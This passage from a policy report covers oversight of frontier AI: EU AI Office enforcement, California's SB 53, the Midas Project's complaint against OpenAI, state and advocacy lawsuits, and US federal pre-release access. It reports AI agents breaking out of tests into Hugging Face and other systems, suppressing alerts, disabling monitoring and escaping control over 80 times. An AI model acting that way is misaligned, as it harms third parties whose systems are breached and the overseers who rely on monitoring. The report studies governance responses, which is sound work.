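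The third step resembles the promises to pause that Anthropic and other companies weakened. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, even when it faces competition from less careful rivals. But each company still writes its own criteria, so two signatories could test equally dangerous models, set different limits, and both decide to release. When a company changes its framework, it must record how and why, so the AI Office can at least see when a limit has changed.

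This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that they wanted a regulator to approve each company's rules first. Under the code, a company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, but it doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the framework.

#### Commitment 8: who inside the company is responsible

Commitment 8 covers who at a provider manages systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report published in October, analyses how providers should interpret it. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it considers most in need of clarification. That measure divides the work into four responsibilities, and the code suggests who might hold each one:

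| Responsibility | Task | Possible holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A risk committee of the board |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Heads of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners and watch whether their measures work | A chief risk officer who doesn't run research or product |
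| Assurance | Check independently whether the whole process is adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

Suppose a new model is very good at finding weaknesses in software. The head of research is responsible for the risk, so she decides which tests to run and which safeguards to add. The chief risk officer helps to design the tests and tracks whether customers are getting around the safeguards. Internal auditors check whether the company ran the tests as it claims, and report their findings to the board. The board's risk committee can then question the head of research before the company releases the model.

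The separation matters because the head of research probably also wants to release the model on time. At Boeing, employees who approved designs for the government worked under managers who also wanted the product out on time. Measure 8.1 gives the board a source of information independent of the people in charge of the product.

Measure 8.2 requires the company to give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing power, a safety team can't run large tests, however senior its head is. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy "risk culture", which includes letting employees challenge decisions without fear of retaliation.

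The October report gives companies priorities for each of these measures and a detailed checklist for the first. It draws on the wording and purpose of the code and on good practice in other safety-critical industries. A checklist will help the AI Office see whether a company has filled the four roles, but whistleblowers are more likely to reveal problems such as an auditor being afraid to contradict the head of research.

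### The AI Office's powers

In the year before enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Office held technical discussions with companies about how to comply. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the office's approach as very cooperative.

The Commission planned to rely on formal alerts from a panel of independent scientists as a partial substitute for enforcement in that year, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. But it did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could raise an alert for ten of the twelve months.

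Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had a series of powers that become more severe:

1. **Information (Article 91).** It can require a provider to hand over documents, such as test results and details of training data.
2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents are not enough, or the scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
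3. **Measures (Article 93).** It can require the provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In the most extreme case, it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fines (Article 101).** The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which Christoph calculates would be over €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Before using the second or third power, the Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company promises to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding and close the matter. This could stop the company from dropping a voluntary commitment when a rival releases a better model.

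Rules for using these powers followed on 10 August. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* covers how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses outside experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before a fine. Hill reports that enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025. That exemption will matter less each month because companies replace their models quickly.

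#### Models that are still in testing

During tests in summer 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, and models from Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' systems. It is unclear whether the Act covers such tests, because it is largely a law about products and exempts some research and testing that takes place before a product reaches the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers argue this exemption puts the tests out of the AI Office's reach.

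The Commission disagrees and told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The safety chapter also covers development before release, so signatories have accepted that they must manage risks at that stage. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to an unreleased model.

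The answer matters because the Act's strongest penalty short of a very large fine is to remove a model from the market, which has no effect on a model that runs only inside the company. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin adds that a provider can say it has switched to another model. He suggests that regulators specify safeguards to prevent a repeat, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has solved the problem. Such an order would be more useful in a case like Hugging Face, if the Commission's reading of the law holds up in court.

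### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports what the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said about them. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and asked:

- how they protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
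- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety advice from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The Commission did not send these questions to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them. It sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies that had either failed to publish the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions.

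The requests were a mild first step. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information", and according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), such requests come before any formal investigation. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine.

In October the Commission turned to the incidents. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November, according to a report summarised by Uuk, the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

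The companies' replies are confidential, so outsiders can judge them only by what the AI Office did next. The October requests are fairly strong evidence that the Office thought voluntary cooperation had left gaps. The November questions are more ambiguous, because the first answers may have been evasive or may have been good enough to raise further questions.

The Commission has shown within a few months that it is willing to use its new powers against large American companies, at least to ask questions. This was not certain beforehand. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, and threatened that Europe would pay a "very big price".

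It is too early to tell whether the powers make models safer. By late November, the only known enforcement steps against model providers were requests for information. The absence of fines means little, because, as Christoph points out, none of the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act led to a fine within a year. Companies may also have improved their security because of the bad publicity over the summer, or because American laws were about to take effect. Nobody can separate these causes unless the Commission publishes some of what it learns. A first evaluation under Article 92 would reveal more than another round of questions, because the Office could run its own tests and compare the results with a company's claims.

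### Whether the AI Office has enough people

Estimates of the Office's technical staff vary slightly. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. A Commission official told Soares that the AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team 34, out of 145 in the whole Office. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over 40, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

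Whichever figure is right, it is well below what experts recommend. The drafters of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. Christoph cites a report by the non-profit Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has proposed 38 additional posts for the AI Office, subject to the 2027 budget. Even if the safety team got all of them, it would have 76 people.

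Whether a safety team of 38 is large enough depends on how many companies it must supervise. The drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties for systemic risk. That would allow between two and eight people for each provider, enough to read reports carefully and perhaps run some tests. But the drafters also warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, including many no longer among the most advanced. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one. Unless it does, each member of the team could have several models to supervise.

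Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. This is good advice for severe risks, though it leaves the Office less time for copyright, which produced most of the first requests.

Pay and hiring methods may matter as much as the number of posts. The UK's AI Security Institute recruited experts from leading developers by approaching them directly, paying well above normal government rates and hiring quickly. The drafters told the Commission to do the same, warning that it would otherwise lose such experts to London.

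#### The scientific panel

The AI Office can also draw on the scientific panel, whose 60 members advise it on risks and how to test models. Most members work at universities, and the rest work for public bodies, research organisations or civil society, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. They serve for two years in a personal capacity. The panel can request information and formally alert the Office to a possible systemic risk, as described in the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. An alert gives the Office legal grounds to evaluate a model. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about models escaping control, how well people can monitor them, and AI that improves itself.

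The panel brings in expertise that the Office couldn't easily hire, such as that of Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of the evaluator Apollo Research. But the pool of experts is small. Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who chaired two of the groups that wrote the code, now advise on enforcing it. They know what each measure was meant to achieve, but might be slow to notice if one doesn't work. The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest, so outsiders can at least look for such conflicts.

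### Who can complain

Outsiders can report suspected breaches to the AI Office in three ways, but each one is open to different people and covers different rules. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* compares them:

| Channel | Who may use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly | No |
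| Downstream channel | Companies that build an AI system on someone else's general-purpose model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by the model's provider | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Harmful practices and other breaches of the Act | Yes, if they wish |

Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, confirms that consumers and public-interest organisations may use the general complaint tool. But the tool covers only AI systems, mainly those built by the same company as the underlying model or included in a very large online platform, and it expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A campaign group could therefore use it to complain that a chatbot uses a banned form of manipulation, but not that the chatbot's developer had failed to assess the model for biological risks.

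Downstream companies have the right to make that second complaint, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), but they are poorly placed to use it. A company that builds a writing assistant on OpenAI's model may notice if the documentation is incomplete, but it sees no more of OpenAI's internal safety tests than any other outsider. Few companies will want to accuse a supplier their product depends on, especially when they must give their name and, as PPC Land points out, the provider can get access to the file while defending itself.

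The whistleblower tool is the most promising channel for reporting severe risks, because employees may know that a company skipped a test. It is open to staff, contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The safety chapter's drafters had asked for such a channel in July 2025, and the Commission opened one that November. But Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* warned at the time that users would not have the Act's legal protection against retaliation until August 2026. The tool's secure inbox lets whistleblowers answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are, which should make anonymous reports more useful.

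### Civil society's place in the system

Tripartism would give public-interest groups three powers, and Europe's arrangements for general-purpose models fall well short of all of them.

The Act protects the confidentiality of what companies send to the AI Office. Some panel members work for civil-society organisations, but they have signed confidentiality declarations and can't share what they see with their colleagues. The AI Office briefed the Advisory Forum on its enforcement work in November, according to Uuk, but a briefing provides much less information than access to the files would.

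Civil-society groups could comment on drafts of the code, but they lost the argument over fundamental rights. They have even less of a role now that the code is in use. Its signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. Only model providers can sign the code, so the taskforce's members are companies. Wider membership is possible, since fact-checkers and campaign groups were able to sign the 2022 version of the EU's disinformation code. A taskforce of companies can still be useful for technical questions, such as what a report should contain. But its members could agree on a lenient interpretation of a vague measure before anyone outside has heard about it.

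The AI Act doesn't let public-interest groups sue a provider for breaching Articles 53 to 55. Only the Commission can enforce those articles, and the groups can't use its general complaints tool to ask it to do so.

Civil society organisations can apply pressure in public. Before the Commission's powers took effect, SaferAI and other organisations wrote to its leaders urging them to use the powers early. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent EU leaders an open letter demanding that information requests lead to evaluations and fines where necessary. They also identified a basic weakness, which is that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

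More staff would help with that, but the Commission could also give outsiders a bigger role with little extra effort. It could accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55 from public-interest groups, which might have evidence from testing a public model or reading a company's published framework. It could also ask for comments before it makes a company's promises binding. Christoph notes that the procedure for making them binding closely resembles one in EU competition law. Under competition law, the Commission must first publish a summary of the company's offer and let third parties respond. Article 93 of the AI Act does not require this, so the Commission and a developer could agree on how to deal with a systemic risk before the people exposed to it knew about the negotiations.

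## American laws that hold developers to their own safety rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and follow safety rules. Since January 2026 the state has been able to seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own rules. The law leaves most of the content of those rules to the developer, whereas the EU's code of practice sets out in detail what a safety framework must contain. The EU's AI Office can also test a model to check its provider's claims.

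### What SB 53 requires

The law, printed in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A large developer must:

1. write a framework covering ten subjects, among them its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside testers, and the risks from using its models inside the company;
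2. publish the framework, comply with it and review it every year;
3. publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising the assessments of catastrophic risk it made under the framework and their results;
4. send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months;
5. avoid materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about its compliance.

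A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and can't exceed $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The Act does not explain how to count violations, and its penalty section does not authorize taking a model off the market.

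A developer violates SB 53 if its framework says it will test every new model for biological risks for a month and it then tests one for a week, even if that model turns out to be harmless. A rival that promised only "appropriate testing" could probably test for a week without violating the law.

SB 53 resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, but no regulator approves the company's rules and no government inspectors check the work of its internal inspectors. A developer can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act would not stop a company from dropping a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it would require the company to publish its reasons.

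New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same model. It also applies to developers with revenue above $500 million, requires them to publish safety frameworks, and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers must register with the state and report serious incidents sooner than California requires.

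### Trust but verify

SB 53 is the successor to a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that he wanted rules informed by evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. A working group then produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its principles on "an ethos of 'trust but verify'".

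*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, sets out the reasoning behind SB 53. A government that regulates AI early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Because companies have much of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies are supposed to verify what the companies claim.

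California's SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on checking what they do. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) likewise finds that the law requires no independent audit and creates no dedicated regulator. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, the attorney general brings cases, and the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, but none of them is required to test models.

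Legislators also weakened the bill before they passed it. A California State Assembly committee's list of amendments includes a cut in the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. Another change took away the attorney general's power to make rules. The Department of Technology instead makes recommendations to the legislature, which must pass a new law to update the definitions.

Ziosi and colleagues support the approach but say California still has to increase the number of people and organisations able to evaluate models, make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The law is poorly suited to the last task because its main public report comes out when a company releases a model. A developer could use an unreleased model to build several successors, and the state would see only summaries of the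 developer's own risk assessments.

Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined organisations with a stake in the system. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, the adviser Dean Ball is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen works for the Office of Emergency Services. Their knowledge is useful, but other sources are better for the argument that California trusted the companies too much.

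### The Midas Project's case against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, the non-profit that had graded companies' Seoul frameworks, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published a new safety framework in May, then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing the risk tiers that the framework describes.

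OpenAI identifies its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document SB 53 requires. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It defines tiers from 1 to 3 for every category except harmful manipulation. A model in tier 2 for loss of control, for example, can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably avoid detection by several kinds of monitoring. OpenAI calls the manipulation category "exploratory", so its lack of tiers is hard to count as a breach. Manipulation is also outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

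OpenAI told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" it complied. It had assessed the new models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and placed Astra at that policy's highest level for cyber risk. It called the older policy the foundation of its approach and said the new framework explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. OpenAI had said much the same when it announced the new framework.

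The framework's wording gives OpenAI a reasonable defence on the tiers themselves. In it, OpenAI commits to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and does not expressly promise to publish a tier number for each model.

OpenAI's position on loss of control is weaker. Three passages count against it:

- OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, with no "where practicable" attached.
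- It also writes that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk.
- It says it documents the results in a report that serves as its transparency report under SB 53. The Act requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results in that report.

If OpenAI assessed loss of control, it should therefore have published a summary when it released each model. If it didn't assess the risk, it seems to have departed from its framework. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control, so results under that policy can't substitute for the summary. OpenAI might answer that it covered parts of the subject under other headings, such as AI self-improvement, but it would then have to show where.

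A court would have to decide whether any of this is a violation, and the financial stakes are small. OpenAI would owe at most $3 million if each of the three releases counted as one violation, or at most $9 million if each missing tier counted separately across the three defined categories in each release.

The dispute also gives other developers a reason to write vague frameworks. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because OpenAI had described specific tiers. SB 53 limits this vagueness only a little, by requiring every framework to describe the developer's thresholds.

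#### What an outside group could do

The Midas Project built its case by comparing OpenAI's framework with the "system cards" OpenAI publishes about its models. It noticed what was missing and took the result to the press. Before SB 53, it could have made the same comparison with a voluntary policy, but it could only have accused OpenAI of breaking a promise. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan and Forlini that companies can choose their own rules but then have to follow them.

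The group could not make OpenAI say whether it had assigned tiers privately, and it could not sue under SB 53. It also could not use the public's route to the Office of Emergency Services, which is only for reporting critical safety incidents. The Office must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. California's public records law does not help either, because SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblowers' reports.

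Other groups have checked OpenAI against a different legal document, the agreement it signed with California's attorney general in October 2025 as a condition of restructuring its business. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) grades OpenAI's conduct a year after the agreement. It accepts that OpenAI met a requirement to add a director who sits only on its non-profit's board, but objects that almost all the other directors still sit on the company's board too. Here too, the critics could compare public facts with a written promise but had to leave enforcement to the state.

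### Who counts as a whistleblower

Employees can see when a developer has skipped a test, even if outsiders can't. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let employees report anonymously within the company, and must tell the employee each month what they have done about the report.

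The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell objects in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

"Illusion" is too strong a word, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place. An engineer outside the safety team who learns that the company has ignored its own framework can still report this to the authorities as a breach of the law. The gap is in reporting dangers that break no rule. Suppose the engineer sees that a test environment is easy to escape, but the company's framework contains no commitments about test environments. A member of the safety team could report this under SB 53, but the engineer would have to find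 some other law that the company was breaking.

Because SB 53 holds developers to their own safety rules rather than to detailed standards set by law, the less a company promises, the fewer violations its ordinary employees can report. The law's whistleblower protection covers only employees, whereas the EU's whistleblower tool also accepts reports from contractors and shareholders. SB 53 doesn't protect anyone who takes evidence to a journalist or a group like the Midas Project.

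### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, but the incident triggered no duty to disclose under California's SB 53. On 21 August OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill a year earlier, asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, calls OpenAI the first major AI developer to seek changes to it. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted the law to require stronger security throughout development.

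Sceptics might say OpenAI was asking for rules its competitors would struggle to meet. OpenAI says that better security for training and testing has required substantial engineering work and a lot of computing power, and has delayed its research. *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, a chief executive who thinks a large company can absorb such costs more easily than its rivals. The request could also improve OpenAI's image with regulators and investors after an embarrassing summer.

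How much stricter rules would hurt rivals depends on who has to follow them. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. If the new rules did the same, they would apply to companies such as Google that can afford to comply. They would be a real barrier if they applied to every developer above the computing threshold.

A better reason for caution is OpenAI's narrow definition of a serious incident. It would exclude an attack by an agent on OpenAI's own systems alone, because the agent would not have bypassed a third party's security. The proposal would address such an attack through its security requirements, if at all. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, which may be an early sign of this problem. Still, the July break-in is a strong argument that the law should cover models in testing,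 whatever OpenAI's motives.

### California's lawsuit

In September, without waiting for an amendment, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the break-in. He served a subpoena on 30 September. According to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), his office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November. These steps concerned the break-in and similar incidents, and the office did not present them as a response to the Midas Project's allegation about risk tiers.

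The front page of the state's complaint cites two older laws, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public by claiming to run its tests under strict control. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares, and is more often used in cases about pollution or blocked roads. Under this law, the state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

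Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to stop the practices and remove the nuisance, repayment of money OpenAI obtained improperly, surrender of any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total penalty would depend on what counts as a violation. If a court counted 80 incidents against both the OpenAI Foundation and its company, the total would be $400,000. If it counted every customer who read a misleading statement, the total could run into billions.

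The court orders would matter more than the money because a judge in this case could tell OpenAI how to change its testing, while SB 53's penalty section would let the state fine OpenAI after a breach. SB 53 states that its duties add to those in other laws, so the state doesn't have to choose between them.

The California Attorney General's Office argues in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave unpredictably, deliberately removed their safeguards for some experiments, and then ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. SB 53 punishes this kind of failure when the policy is part of a published framework.

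OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also reports that OpenAI pointed to its stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published since July. Pusateri's argument could weaken OpenAI's defense, because if every major lab knows about the problem, OpenAI could have foreseen it. None of the allegations has been tested at trial.

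The case has already shown that a state can learn more with a subpoena than others can with a questionnaire, though a company with good lawyers can still slow the process. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Scorecard publishers and campaign groups had not been able to establish the larger number. But the state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

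#### Campaign groups go to court as well

Four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in the same court. The lead plaintiff in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is Irreplaceable Education Fund. The groups want the court to halt further development of the companies' models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

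Outside groups can therefore sue, even though SB 53 doesn't give them the right to, but they face more obstacles than the state does. Unlike the attorney general, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must show that it lost money or property because of the practice. The groups also have less evidence. Their complaint opens with incidents reported by newspapers and broadcasters, whereas the state could cite an admission that OpenAI made to state investigators. The groups' request for a freeze on five companies' new models is also far more drastic than the state's request for better security for one company's tests.

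### Federal access before release

California can act against a developer after something has gone wrong, but SB 53 gives it no right to examine a model before its release. The federal government has moved towards such a right without a new statute. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, which is longer than outside evaluators usually get. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

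On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

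By law, American developers can release a model without a licence, which is permission that officials can later take away. But they have all now seen the government pull two leading models off the market for almost three weeks. A developer that expects to earn billions from its next release will be reluctant to refuse a "voluntary" request from officials with that power, or to release a model while those officials still have doubts.

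Ordinary licensing has published rules. For example, an airliner manufacturer can read the standards its aircraft must meet and can challenge a refusal to certify it. An AI developer doesn't have that security. As of early November the administration was refusing to release information on its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without published criteria, a developer can't be sure what to fix, its rivals can't tell whether officials treat everyone alike, and the public can't tell whether a model that officials allowed was safe.

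The government's main answer is that the order's text makes access voluntary and creates no licence. The government can also argue that models that can hack or help with weapons are a matter of national security, that Congress has not passed a law to deal with them, and that export controls were available at once. Publishing its tests could show hostile states what it is worried about and let developers train their models to pass them. The restoration of Anthropic's models within weeks also suggests that officials did not want a lasting ban.

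These are good reasons to keep the content of some tests secret, but not to hide who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can appeal. The European Commission has published rules on how it will get access to models and how a provider can respond before being fined, without publishing its test questions.

The June action is evidence against Ayres and Braithwaite's warning that agencies can rarely use their most drastic powers. Developers now have reason to take the threat of those powers seriously, but it will guide their behaviour well only if they know what would lead an agency to use them.

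The federal government also has more conventional powers. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, served formal demands on OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Companies are also asking for a more regular system. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release and for legal security requirements on developers.

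### The Pentagon as customer and overseer

The government also buys the models it examines, and the two roles can conflict. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security.

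Courts have disagreed about whether the government could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

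The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The argument has some merit, because an army can't easily rely on a tool if the supplier might change how it behaves during an operation. The government, like any customer, may also buy from someone else. But officially labelling a company a danger goes further than declining to buy its product. The label can damage the company well beyond the lost contract, and other developers will have noticed what happened to a company that insisted on limits.

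Developers therefore face opposite pressures from California's SB 53 and the Pentagon. Under SB 53, a developer risks a fine if it departs from its published safety rules, whereas Anthropic got into trouble with the Pentagon for holding to a limit. SB 53 largely gives way to the federal government, because it excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

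The dispute also makes the secrecy of the federal access framework harder to defend. The Commerce Department may have had good reasons for its action against Anthropic in June, but the government was also in conflict with the company over a contract. Without published criteria, it can't easily prove that the decision was only about safety. An overseer that is separate from the buyer, or that at least gives its reasons to a court, would have less need to prove its motives.

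### Competing bills in Congress

A federal statute could supply the missing rules. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Three parts of the draft are important for the division of oversight:

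- The people who evaluate models would not need a licence.
- The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
- Federal law would override some state laws.

The first is surprising coming from Anthropic, because Clark, who works there, had joined Hadfield in arguing for licensed private regulators. An evaluator with no licence to lose has less reason to resist a client who wants a lenient report. Illinois's audit law has the same weakness, because it doesn't require auditors to be licensed.

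The court requirement would fix one fault of the June action, because officials would have to give reasons to an independent judge. But it would set a very high standard of proof. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether its models had crossed its own thresholds. If a developer with full access can't settle that question, the government will seldom be able to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. A law could keep court review but require less proof, for example by letting officials delay a release for a few weeks when a developer has not shown adequate evidence of safety.

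The override could do the most damage to existing laws. ARI argues that SB 53 is too weak to be a national standard, and quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". Replacing it with an even weaker federal law would end the one American duty that let the Midas Project accuse a developer of breaking the law by ignoring its own framework. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The wording matters because, by its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

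## Incident reports and incident databases

Regulators and courts can respond to a failure only after somebody notices it and tells them. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into an American AI company and an Australian government portal. The company noticed the attack within days, while the Australian government heard about its breach roughly three months later.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

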